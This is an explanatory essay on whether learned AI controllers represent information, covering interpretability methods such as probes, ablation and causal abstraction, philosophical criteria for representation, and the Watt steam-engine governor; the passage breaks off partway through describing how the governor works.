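# Do learned AI controllers represent and process information?

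## What a learned controller is and how its insides are examined

A learned controller is a system that repeatedly turns sensor readings into actions, using a rule acquired through training rather than one written by hand. Examples include programs that play video games, agents that navigate simulated buildings, and software that drives a robot arm. In most recent controllers, the rule is a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers to compute actions from the readings.

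Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a red cup and a blue cup, and it picks up the red cup when someone types an instruction to do so. Watching the arm does not show whether anything inside the robot represented the cup or whether a pattern of pixels simply triggered a pattern of motor commands. If the red cup was the right answer in every training scene that looked like this one, a network that ignores the instruction would have done just as well. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for current robot policies.

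The word "represent" is part of the difficulty. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activity between input and output a representation. Philosophers reserve the word for an internal component whose function is to encode something about the outside world and so to drive behaviour. On the looser usage, every network represents by definition, which makes the question about the cup trivial. A more neutral term is *internal state*, which means any measurable state inside the controller, whether or not it represents anything. A network's activations, the values its units take for a given input, are one example.

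### The control loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes a controller's internal state at time step $t$ as $z_t$. The controller's *policy* $\pi$, the learned mapping from states to actions, selects an action $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. The surroundings then change, and the controller receives a new observation $o_{t+1}$. A state update function $SU$ combines the old state, the action and the new observation into the next internal state, $z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, and the cycle repeats. For the robot arm, the observation is a camera picture and the action is a small movement of the gripper, so picking up one cup takes many cycles.

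Because each action affects the next observation, a controller partly produces its own inputs. This can reduce what it needs to store, since the next picture will usually show the cup's position if the controller needs it again. It also complicates measurement. An internal state that triggers a leftward movement will correlate with the gripper being on the left a moment later, because the state caused the gripper to move there, not because it registered the gripper's position.

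A controller without memory selects its action from the current observation alone, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, while one with memory also uses a summary of the past, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, m_t)$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many formulations assume the observation shows everything relevant, in which case the summary adds nothing. But suppose someone puts the red cup in one of two identical drawers, closes both, and asks the robot to fetch it. The picture is the same whichever drawer holds the cup, so a memoryless controller has to treat the two cases alike. *HeLM* (2026) states the general condition: the probability of the true state given the current observation differs from its probability given the whole history.

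Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. According to *ActMem* (2026), most of them use only the current observation, even when the network they build on can process video. Some systems add memory. The system in *HeLM* keeps a written log of events. *Remember what you did?* (2026) describes a recurrent module, a network that feeds its own state back into itself at every step, which summarises the history using the robot's past actions as its training signal. A controller without memory also has internal states, but it computes them afresh from each image and doesn't keep them.

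### How controllers are trained

In *reinforcement learning*, the controller acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward after each action. The arm might get 1 for lifting the requested cup and 0 for everything else. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Many algorithms also train a *value function*. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) defines this as an estimate of the long-run reward expected from a given state if the controller keeps following a particular policy.

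In *imitation learning*, a person demonstrates the task by steering the arm through it many times, and training adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation is close to what the person did. This requires no reward. The network can learn to use any regularity in the demonstrations that predicts the person's action, even one unrelated to the person's reasons.

*Evolutionary search* starts with a population of random controllers. It scores each one's attempt at the task, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. It needs only an overall score for each controller, not scores for individual actions.

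All of these methods score what the controller does without specifying its internal states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Researchers therefore have to investigate what a controller has learned.

### Mutual information

"Information" has a precise meaning here, and it is weaker than the everyday one. Start with uncertainty. The *entropy* of a variable $X$ is

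$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

If the red cup stands on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the entropy of its position is 1 bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no question. The *mutual information* between the cup's position $X$ and an internal state $Y$ is the amount by which reading $Y$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

A single unit in the network can be on or off. If it is on exactly when the cup is on the left, it carries 1 bit about the cup's position. If it switches on and off regardless of the cup, it carries 0 bits. If it matches the cup's side nine times out of ten, whichever side that is, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so it carries about 0.53 bits. A unit that is on exactly when the cup is on the right also carries 1 bit, because mutual information measures how strongly the unit's state depends on the cup's position, not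 which state goes with which side.

Carrying information is therefore an easy standard to meet. The raw camera picture meets it, and so do the first numbers the network computes from the picture, long before anything has singled out a cup. Barez and colleagues caution that such measures do not directly establish causal mechanisms.

*Divide-and-Remember* (2026) measures a robot's memory with a more demanding, conditional version, $I(a_t; m_t \mid o_t)$, which is the information that the memory provides about the action beyond what the current observation provides. In the example of the two closed drawers, the picture alone doesn't determine the correct action, but the picture and the memory together do, so the memory provides 1 bit. The paper notes that the memory only needs to be enough to reproduce the expert's action. On this measure, a stored "reach left" would score as well as a stored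 "the cup is in the left drawer".

### Reading internal states

Researchers usually start examining what information an internal state carries with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a chosen feature from internal states. For the arm, they would record the activations $h$ of one layer in several thousand scenes, label each recording with the side the cup was on, and fit a formula such as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. Training sets $W$ and $b$, and the function $g$ turns $Wh + b$ into a prediction. If the probe then predicts the cup's side correctly in new scenes, the position is decodable from that layer. A probe this simple is called *linear*. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, can recover information that the layer encodes nonlinearly.

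However, a flexible enough probe may learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the network's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check that probing studies still use. Its real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. Its *control task* used the same activations but gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random tag. ELMo cannot have encoded these tags, so a probe that succeeds on the control task must have memorised which tag goes with each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

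A small neural-network probe and a linear probe were almost equally accurate on parts of speech (97.3% and 97.2%), but the neural network scored 92.8% on the random tags and the linear probe 71.2%. Selectivity, the part-of-speech score minus the random-tag score, was therefore 4.5 points for the neural network and 26 for the linear probe. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

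*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task gives each word one permanent tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. It argued that the ideal solution to such a task is therefore pure memorisation, and that the task looks nothing like natural language. It proposed the control function as a baseline instead. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, then showed that the errors of the two approaches are the same apart from irrelevant terms, and found that both select much the same probes in practice.

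A robot arm has no vocabulary, so experimenters have to adapt the check. Running the same probe on a network with random weights is a baseline that carries over easily. The camera image already shows the cup, so a probe may well detect it even in a network that has learned nothing. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a feature is absent, since the feature may be present in a format that the probe cannot read.

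Probes also find only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* works without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation pattern $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, typically with several times as many entries as the layer has units. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each entry is active and $D$ rebuilds the activations from that list. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a given entry, or *feature*, and name it: "cup near gripper", say. The name is a hypothesis. Depending on the experimenters' choices, the autoencoder may yield one broad feature or several narrow ones, and, as Williams and colleagues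 observe, the field lacks a principled way to decide between the results.

### Changing internal states

Probes and autoencoders do not change the controller. To learn whether an internal state affects the action, experimenters have to alter the state and see what the controller does. This is called an *intervention*.

*Ablation* removes something. The experimenter might set a unit to zero, or delete a single direction from a layer. One version, amnesic probing, builds on a probe: it takes the direction $w$ that the probe reads and subtracts from the activations whatever lies along it,

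$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

If the arm now reaches left and right indiscriminately, the deleted information probably contributed to its choice. If the arm behaves as before, the result is less conclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. As with any ablation, the deletion may also have damaged something other than its target.

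*Activation patching* copies a state from one run into another. The experimenter records a layer's activations while the cup is on the left, then runs the controller with the cup on the right and overwrites that layer with the recording. If the arm reaches for the empty spot on the left, the copied state was enough to redirect it. This result is harder to attribute to damage, which would not be expected to send the arm left in particular.

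*Steering* adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average activations in two kinds of scene. According to Barez and colleagues, steering is often effective but brittle, because a direction that works for one task or model may fail on another, and the added vector can shift several features at once.

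Researchers developed much of this toolkit for language and image networks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of vision-language-action models (VLAs), describes how researchers have since applied probes, steering and sparse autoencoders to robot policies.

### What each experiment can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability research, sort claims about network internals with a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence on one rung does not license a claim on a higher one. Their own example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Transposed to the arm, the ladder looks like this:

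| Kind of claim | Question | Evidence | Supports | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does this state vary with the cup's position? | Probes, sparse autoencoders | The position is decodable here | Whether the arm's choice depends on it |
| Intervention | Does changing this state change where the arm reaches, on average? | Ablation, patching, steering | Changing the state alters the reach under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only route, or the one the network normally takes |
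| Counterfactual | In this one episode, would a different state have led the arm to the other cup? | A model of what would have stayed fixed, or a controlled rerun | It would have, in this episode | Whether the same holds in other episodes |

The state $h$ is associated with the action $y$ when $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, meaning that seeing $h$ changes what one should expect of $y$. An intervention concerns $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where $do$ marks that the experimenter set the state. This distribution can differ from $p(y \mid h)$ because an earlier layer may affect both the state and the action by separate routes, in which case the state can predict the action perfectly without influencing it.

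Evidence from interventions can also fall short of the claims based on it. Joshi and colleagues stress that a steering vector can move the arm without being a variable that the network ordinarily uses in its computation. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use to mean only "is decodable". Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

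Counterfactual claims are the hardest to verify. A simulator makes this easier, because an experimenter can restore a saved episode and rerun it with one state changed. The experimenter must still choose what to hold fixed. If the state is changed for only one step, the next camera image may undo the effect, but keeping the change in place for the whole episode is a different experiment.

### Explaining a mistake

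Examining a controller's insides is most clearly useful when the controller makes a mistake. Suppose a robot arm is asked for the red cup and picks up the blue one. Some internal state may have had the red cup on the wrong side, and the arm acted on it. The state may have had the position right, but the later layers didn't use it. Or there may have been no such state, only a habit of reaching left in scenes like this one. These failures look the same from outside but need different fixes. Better cameras might correct a false internal state, but they wouldn't help if the action layers don't use a correct one. In that case, the training would have to include scenes in which the same table calls for different cups on different occasions.

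Probes and interventions can help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a probe reads "left" when the red cup is on the right, and patching in the state from a correctly handled scene sends the arm to the right. This suggests that the controller represented the cup's position incorrectly. If the probe reads "right" but the arm does not move accordingly, this suggests that the controller represented the position correctly but did not use it. It is harder to show that the controller did not represent the position at all, because a failed probe proves little.

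Measuring dependence is not enough to call a state *false*, though, because a unit that is wrong about the cup every time still carries a full bit of information about it. We also need to establish what the unit was supposed to indicate, which depends on the criteria for representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) groups these criteria by whether they require that a state carries information, that the information is in a usable form, or that it is used.

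## Criteria for saying that a controller represents or uses information

A controller with only two internal states is enough to show how the criteria differ. Suppose a neural network keeps a car in its lane. It receives a camera image and outputs a steering angle, and its last hidden layer contains two units. Unit A gives the car's offset from the centre of the lane in centimetres. It takes the values −30, −10, +10 and +30 equally often, and positive numbers mean that the car is too far right. Unit B is 1 by day and 0 at night, half the time each, whatever the car's position. The steering angle in degrees, with positive numbers to the right, is

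$$s = -0.5A + 0 \cdot B.$$

A car that is 30 cm too far right therefore steers 15 degrees to the left. Unit A carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits about the offset, unit B carries 1 bit about the time of day, and linear probes decode both without error. Interventions show that only A affects the steering. Changing A from +30 to −30 changes the steering from 15 degrees left to 15 degrees right, while changing B has no effect because its weight is zero.

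Now suppose someone knocks the camera and tilts it, making A 20 cm too high. When the car is 10 cm left of centre, A is +10, so the car steers further left. When it is 30 cm left, A is −10, so it steers back to the right. It ends up weaving around a line 20 cm left of centre.

### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort their fields' uses of the word "representation" into three levels.

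At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so any non-constant function of the input counts as a representation. Units A and B both qualify, and a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. This low bar lets researchers study the mathematical properties of internal states without first arguing about which are "really" representations. They can ask whether a layer holds all the information needed for the task (sufficiency) and nothing else (minimality). For steering, A alone is sufficient and minimal, while A and B together are sufficient but not minimal.

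The standard has two serious gaps. It doesn't determine what a state represents. A varies with the car's offset, the position of the white line in the image and the distance to the kerb, so at Level 1 it represents all three. The standard also can't count a state as misrepresenting anything. A still carries its full 2 bits when the camera tilts, just as the unit that is always wrong about the cup loses no information.

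At Level 2, a state must be potentially usable, meaning that it contains information relevant to the system's goals, holds information in a format that later parts of the system could read, or both. Researchers usually test the format with a linear probe, on the assumption that the next layer or brain area could do what the probe does. A meets both criteria. B meets the format criterion, but its relevance depends on the task, since it would help with controlling headlights but not with steering. Signals from the retina are relevant but not in a readable format. They contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to make it explicit.

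Once a researcher has specified a task, a representation can count as mistaken. People often see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose that a brain area responds to a socket exactly as it does to a face. At Level 1, it correctly represents "face or socket". But if the area's task is to find other people, its response to the socket is a mistake. This verdict depends on the researcher's assumptions about the task and the decoder, and Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about them. A usable state may also go unused, as B does.

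At Level 3, a state must affect what happens downstream. A meets this criterion, but B doesn't. Neuroscientists say that one area of the monkey brain represents motion partly because intervening on it changes the monkey's judgement about which way a field of dots is moving. Researchers can also use this kind of evidence to trace an error to its source. If a robot hand closes on empty air, for example, they can look for a state that had the effects a real object would have produced.

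A causal effect doesn't determine what a state is about. Biologists have known for decades that moving dark spots activate part of a frog's brain and that this activity leads the frog to snap, but they still disagree about whether the activity means "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that only become useful later. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound cannot use it until they learn the language. Unit B could likewise become useful if engineers later trained the network to control the headlights.

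Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels or treat them as nested. For example, a mouse's brain activity may trace an imagined route, which can count at Level 2 even though it carries no information about the mouse's current location. However, researchers sometimes think of representation at one level and publish claims at another. In an informal poll at a 2024 computational neuroscience conference, some participants who thought of representation in terms of use published claims about usability, and nobody reported the reverse.

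### Harding's three conditions

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) starts with how we explain a model's mistakes. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To find out whether this explanation is right, we need to know what it would mean for a network to take a noun for a verb.

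Harding divides the network in two at some layer. An upstream part, the encoder, turns an input $s$ into a vector of activations $h(s)$, and a downstream part, the decoder, turns $h(s)$ into an output. The task consists of a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The pattern of activations across the whole task represents a property $Z$ if three conditions hold:

- **Information:** the pattern bears information about $Z$.
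- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent $Z$ for some input.

Each condition has an experiment that uses probes in place of the decoder. For information, a probe must predict $Z$ better than it does in a control condition. For use, an intervention called *ablate* removes only what the probes can read about $Z$, which should lower the system's performance. Two further interventions test for misrepresentation. *Modify* rewrites the activations so that the probes read a different label, which should make the system behave as if the input had that label. *Correct* repairs activations that carry the wrong label, which should improve performance.

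Unit A passes all of these tests. If we ablate it by fixing it at its average, zero, the wheels stay straight and the car no longer corrects its position. If we modify its value from +30 to −30, the car steers out of its lane. If the camera has tilted and we correct the unit by subtracting 20, the car returns to the centre. Unit B passes only the information test. In a large network, the tests are only approximate because nobody can try every probe that might succeed.

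The tilted camera also raises the question of where the mistake lies. Harding distinguishes cases in which the encoder malfunctions from cases in which the inputs have changed since training. Some philosophers, following Karen Neander, deny that the latter are misrepresentations. If the camera mount is part of the controller, the controller has malfunctioned. If the controller is only the network, its inputs have changed and it is doing what it learned to do with such an image. Harding describes an incorrect representation as one that leads the downstream system to process the input as though the input had a property that it lacks. A car 10 cm left of centre that steers as if it were 10 cm right of centre fits this description whether the controller has malfunctioned or its inputs have changed.

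Harding presents the three conditions as components that different theories can specify differently, not as a complete definition. She thinks experimenters can reasonably treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

### Causal abstraction

Harding's tests concern one property at a time, but researchers often want to test whether a network solves a task by following a certain sequence of steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that an explanation can reproduce a network's outputs even though the explanation's intermediate steps do not match the network's.

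Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the idea of matching steps precise. They treat both the network $\mathcal{L}$ and the proposed algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ as *causal models*, meaning sets of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. To run a model is to work out all the values. To intervene is to replace a rule, for example with a fixed value. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a map $\tau$ from network states to algorithm states, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

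$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we get the same answer either way.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a test that psychologists give to children and apes. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second does, and then compares them. Geiger and colleagues wrote out a small network that does this. Two of its hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero when the first two inputs match, and exactly one is positive when they differ, so together the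 two units correspond to the algorithm's first variable.

Training, however, tends to spread a variable over many units. The lane-keeping network would drive identically if it had units $u = A + 10B$ and $v = A - 10B$ in place of A and B, with steering $s = -0.25u - 0.25v$. The offset would then be half the sum of $u$ and $v$, and neither unit alone would give it. To find the offset, we first have to re-describe the units in new coordinates, which Geiger and colleagues call a *translation*. In a network trained on the matching task, researchers could not find the algorithm by grouping units directly, but they found it after rotating the space of activations.

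On this account, a group of activations gets its content from the variable whose role it plays. Harding's information and use conditions then follow easily, but misrepresentation is harder to explain. A network might follow the matching algorithm except on one pair, which it wrongly treats as matching. We can always write down a messier algorithm that agrees with the network on every input, and relative to that algorithm the network has made no mistake.

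The same choice arises for the tilted camera. The reading is false if we describe A as the offset, but true if we describe A as the offset when the camera is level and the offset plus 20 when it is tilted. To say that A is wrong, we have to prefer the simpler description even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons that might justify this preference. A larger system may treat the deviation as an error and tend to correct it, and simpler algorithms may predict better in general. The first reason does not apply to a lane-keeper that has stopped learning.

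### The non-linear representation dilemma

Everything now depends on which translations we permit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we permit all of them, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
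3. At every layer, some pattern of activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives correct answers on the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer still distinguishes every input, any function of the input can be recovered from it with a sufficiently complex map. And since some activation produces each output, the map can be chosen so that every intervention has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

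Their experiments suggest that such maps are often learnable. They measured *interchange-intervention accuracy*, which is how often the network, after activation patching, gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. In a three-layer network trained on the matching task, linear maps lost accuracy by the third layer, while non-linear maps were close to perfect in every layer. A powerful non-linear map reached over 80% even in a network with random weights. One algorithm that only copied the first input stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small.

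Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Only the two larger models learned to name the recipient. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned a sensible algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to master the task only at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once that model was fully trained.

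Researchers who permit only linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, as some small recurrent networks store symbols. But if researchers permit any map, they may learn nothing about the network from a successful alignment.

Geiger and colleagues reply by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some translation connects the two, because the translation gives an experimenter control over the network. But a good explanation should also predict what happens in new situations. If a child uses the matching algorithm to judge pairs of shapes and faces, the child should be able to judge pairs of arrows too. A contorted translation tailored to the observed inputs gives no reason to expect success on new ones.

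Some of Sutter and colleagues' own evidence supports this reply. A map they fitted on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names. They describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The reply is incomplete, though, because their learned maps did work on new examples similar to those used for fitting. The strength of a generalisation test therefore depends on how much the new cases differ from the ones used for fitting.

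A simpler precaution is to compare the results with those from an untrained network, which works for maps as well as probes. For a robot policy or a navigation agent, the most persuasive result would be a simple map that is fitted in some rooms, predicts the effects of interventions in other rooms, and fails on an untrained copy of the network.

### Ramsey's job description

William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state can carry information and cause behaviour without representing anything. He therefore asked for a "job description", an account of how the state serves *as a representation* in the system rather than merely as a link in a causal chain. He mainly questioned whether states that respond reliably to some condition and trigger a response count as representations.

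Unit A looks much like that. The car's position sets A, and A turns the wheels. A mechanical feeler that runs along the kerb and pulls on a rod could do the same job, and few people would say that the rod represents the road. Ramsey and John Krakauer have recently pressed this point. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, the two argue that neuroscientists overstate what they gain from positing representations, because they could explain and predict just as well by calling a state a "causal mediator". Krakauer and Ramsey want the standard of evidence to depend on how higher-level computations use the state.

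A could count as a representation if its value fed several computations, such as steering, speed and a lane-departure warning, or if its effect on the steering depended on other states, such as whether a lane change is planned. Zina Ward makes a related proposal about motor commands. As Sprevak and Fallon summarize it, a command is a representation, and not just a trigger, if the way it brings about its outcome is in a certain sense separable from any one behaviour.

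The clearest case would be a state that guides action when the sensors supply nothing, which is what *decoupling* means here. For example, the car might stay in lane in thick fog by using a stored offset that it updates from its own steering. The state could not be relaying a current signal, because there would be none. Baker and colleagues report that philosophers call abilities "representation-hungry" when they involve things that are distant, non-existent or highly abstract. Such abilities are hard to explain without states whose function depends on what they represent. When the sensors supply everything that matters, the interaction between the system and its surroundings may explain the behaviour without such states.

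Decoupling is probably too strict a requirement for all representation. A person who watches a ball all the way into their hands doesn't need a stored position, but most vision scientists would still say that the visual system represents the ball. Decoupling is more useful as evidence that rules out the simplest alternative, a relay from sensor to action.

### Learned function

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a more permissive job description with two parts. The system must have a *task function*, an outcome that it produces robustly and that some process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. Its internal states must also have *exploitable relations* to the world. One such relation is correlation, as between A and the offset. Another is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside,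 as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. The relation that helps explain how the system performs its task function determines a state's content.

This narrows down what A is about. A correlates with both the car's offset and the white line's position in the image. The outcome that training stabilised is staying in the lane, and the correlation with the line's position helps produce it only because that position normally varies with the offset. The offset therefore explains the success more directly. When the tilted camera separates the two, A still correctly tracks the line's position in the image but misrepresents the car's offset.

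A state's learned function also provides a standard of correctness, which mutual information lacks. The function is what the state is for, given the effects that led training to keep it. This standard meets a requirement from *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpretability research, that a state should be able to misrepresent "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter deciding what counts as accurate.

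Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that learning can give artificial systems functions, as evolution gives a heart the function of pumping blood, but that what a system learns to do depends on the kind of training. In supervised learning, the algorithm compares each output with a target for that input and reduces the difference, regardless of what the output goes on to cause. In reinforcement learning, the controller's actions affect its later inputs and rewards, and the algorithm favours actions partly for these effects.

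Suppose we train two lane-keeping networks that both end up with a unit like A. The first learns by imitation, a form of supervised learning, to reproduce the steering angles that human drivers chose, and training kept its unit A because the unit helped it do so. The second gets a reward for every second it stays in its lane, and training kept its unit A because steering by it kept the car there. The difference hardly matters if the drivers were good. But if they habitually cut corners, a car that cuts a corner does what training shaped the first network to do and fails at what training shaped the second to do.

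Engineers choose careful drivers as demonstrators and discard networks that crash, and this wider selection may give the imitating network the function of staying in its lane after all. Many current systems also go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it may be unclear which stage fixed a state's function. Harding notes this complication for language models, and it applies equally to robot policies built on such models.

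A more basic objection is that, on a historical account, two networks with identical weights would represent different things if one came from training and the other from an accident, even though they would drive the same way. Defenders of historical functions usually accept this consequence. They hold that a function partly explains why a system has the parts it has, and nothing explains why the accidental network has its parts. The objection matters little in practice for the controllers researchers study, because people trained all of them and usually know how.

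### What information processing requires

*Information Processing, Computation, and Cognition* (2011), by Gualtiero Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino, distinguishes processing information from representing something, though people often treat them as the same. It also distinguishes information processing from computation. *Computation*, in the paper's broad sense, means manipulating states according to a rule that is sensitive to differences among the states, whatever they are about. *Information processing* also requires that the states carry information. If we feed the lane-keeping network random noise, it still computes, because it carries out the same multiplications and additions as on the road, but it doesn't process information about any lane.

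To process information about the lane, the network must do more than carry that information in its states. It must also transform those states into further states by a rule that responds to how the original states differ. A photograph of the road carries information about the car's offset but doesn't process it.

Piccinini and Scarantino also distinguish natural information, which rests on reliable correlations, from non-natural information, which can be false, as a sentence can. A controller can process natural information even if none of its states can misrepresent anything. So showing that a controller processes information about the lane can require weaker evidence than showing that it represents the lane.

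The mathematics of information seems to make such processing pointless. If $X$ is the car's offset, $Y$ is the camera image and $g$ is anything the network computes from the image, then

$$I(X; g(Y)) \le I(X; Y).$$

Computation cannot add to the information about the offset that the image already contains. Baker and colleagues argue that it can still increase the amount of usable information, meaning information in a format that the rest of the system can read, even while it discards information overall. In the lane-keeping network, nearly all of this increase happens in the layers before A, which turn thousands of pixel values into one number. The last step only multiplies that number by −0.5.

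### Realists, deflationists and instrumentalists

Suppose every experiment on unit A has come out as described. A *realist* such as Shea thinks it is then a fact that A represents the offset, because A really does have a certain function and stand in a certain relation to the road.

Frances Egan (*Deflating Mental Representation*, 2025) disagrees about the status of the content. On her deflationary view, the scientific theory of a system describes only the mathematical function the system computes and the mechanism that computes it. When researchers add that a state is about the offset, they provide a *gloss*, which connects the computation to the ability they want to explain. If we moved the same two units into a machine that guides a cutting tool along a groove, the computation would be unchanged, but the gloss would be about grooves. Egan claims that nothing in the mechanism singles out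 one content independently of what we want to explain, though she doesn't regard the gloss as false or useless.

An *instrumentalist*, following Daniel Dennett, holds that a system represents something if its behaviour shows a pattern that we can predict by attributing the representation to it. We need not look inside the system. This is a generous standard. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as a goal, without having beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. He doesn't rest this on behaviour alone, but an instrumentalist could agree and say the same of the lane-keeping car.

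In *Representation and Agency* (April 2026), Shea pointed out that an instrumentalist can only attribute representations that fit together, because the attribution rests on a pattern in the behaviour as a whole, whereas a realist attributes them one at a time. Suppose the car also has a lane-departure alarm with its own camera. The steering unit represents the car as 20 cm right of centre, while the alarm's unit represents it as in the middle. A realist can accept both contents and call them inconsistent. For an instrumentalist, it is unclear which position the car as a whole represents.

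Shea concludes that a realist who wants to call a system an agent should also ask whether it has mechanisms that stop one of its actions from undermining what it was trying to achieve with another. The system needs such mechanisms more as it gets better at pursuing goals. So finding well-supported representations layer by layer doesn't yet show that a controller acts on a single coherent picture of its surroundings.

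Interventions won't settle the dispute between Shea and Egan, since both can accept every result and disagree only about the status of the content. Baker and colleagues think that the question of which states "really" represent matters much less once we recognise that there are many legitimate notions of representation. Experiments can still address whether a system has the structure that a given notion requires.

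### Five questions for every controller

The criteria reduce to five questions that we can ask about any internal state of a controller. The answers for the two units show how a state can meet some criteria without meeting others.

| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carried:** does the state depend statistically on the feature? | A probe succeeds and beats its controls | Yes, 2 bits about the offset | Yes, 1 bit about day or night |
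| **Usable:** could later parts of this controller read it? | A simple decoder, of a kind the next layer could implement, succeeds | Yes | Yes |
| **Used:** does the information make a difference to which action the controller selects? | Changing the state changes the action in the way its supposed content predicts | Yes | No |
| **Able to misrepresent:** can the state be wrong, given what training kept it for, and does the controller then act on the error? | The action fits the false content, and correcting the state repairs the action | Yes, with the tilted camera | No, because an error in B affects nothing |
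| **Decoupled:** does the state guide action with respect to something the sensors do not currently supply? | The behaviour survives when the experimenter removes the current signal, and depends on the state | No, the network computes A afresh from each image | No |

Only the question about misrepresentation needs a claim about history or purpose as well as measurements, so it will often be the most contested. Showing that the network uses the offset also takes more than showing some effect on behaviour, because noise injected into almost any layer will disturb the steering. The claim is supported if setting A to the value it has when the car is 30 cm right makes the car steer as it does at that offset.

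The answer to one of these questions can be "yes" even when the answer to an earlier one is "no". For example, a state that stands for an imagined route may guide a later action, and so be decoupled, without carrying information about the present surroundings. A controller can also use a state that no linear probe finds, because the next layer uses it in a nonlinear way.

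## The steam-engine governor and simple feedback controllers

Unit A in the lane-keeping network works much like the swinging arms of the governor that James Watt designed for his steam engines in 1788. Nobody trained the governor, but it is a controller, and all of its parts are visible. Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued about whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

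### How the governor works

A steam engine speeds up when its load falls or the boiler pressure rises, and it slows down when the opposite happens. Watt wanted a constant speed, and he adapted a device that millers already used in windmills. It works in a loop:

1. The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which turns a vertical spindle at a proportional speed.
2. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. The faster it spins, the further they swing outwards and up.
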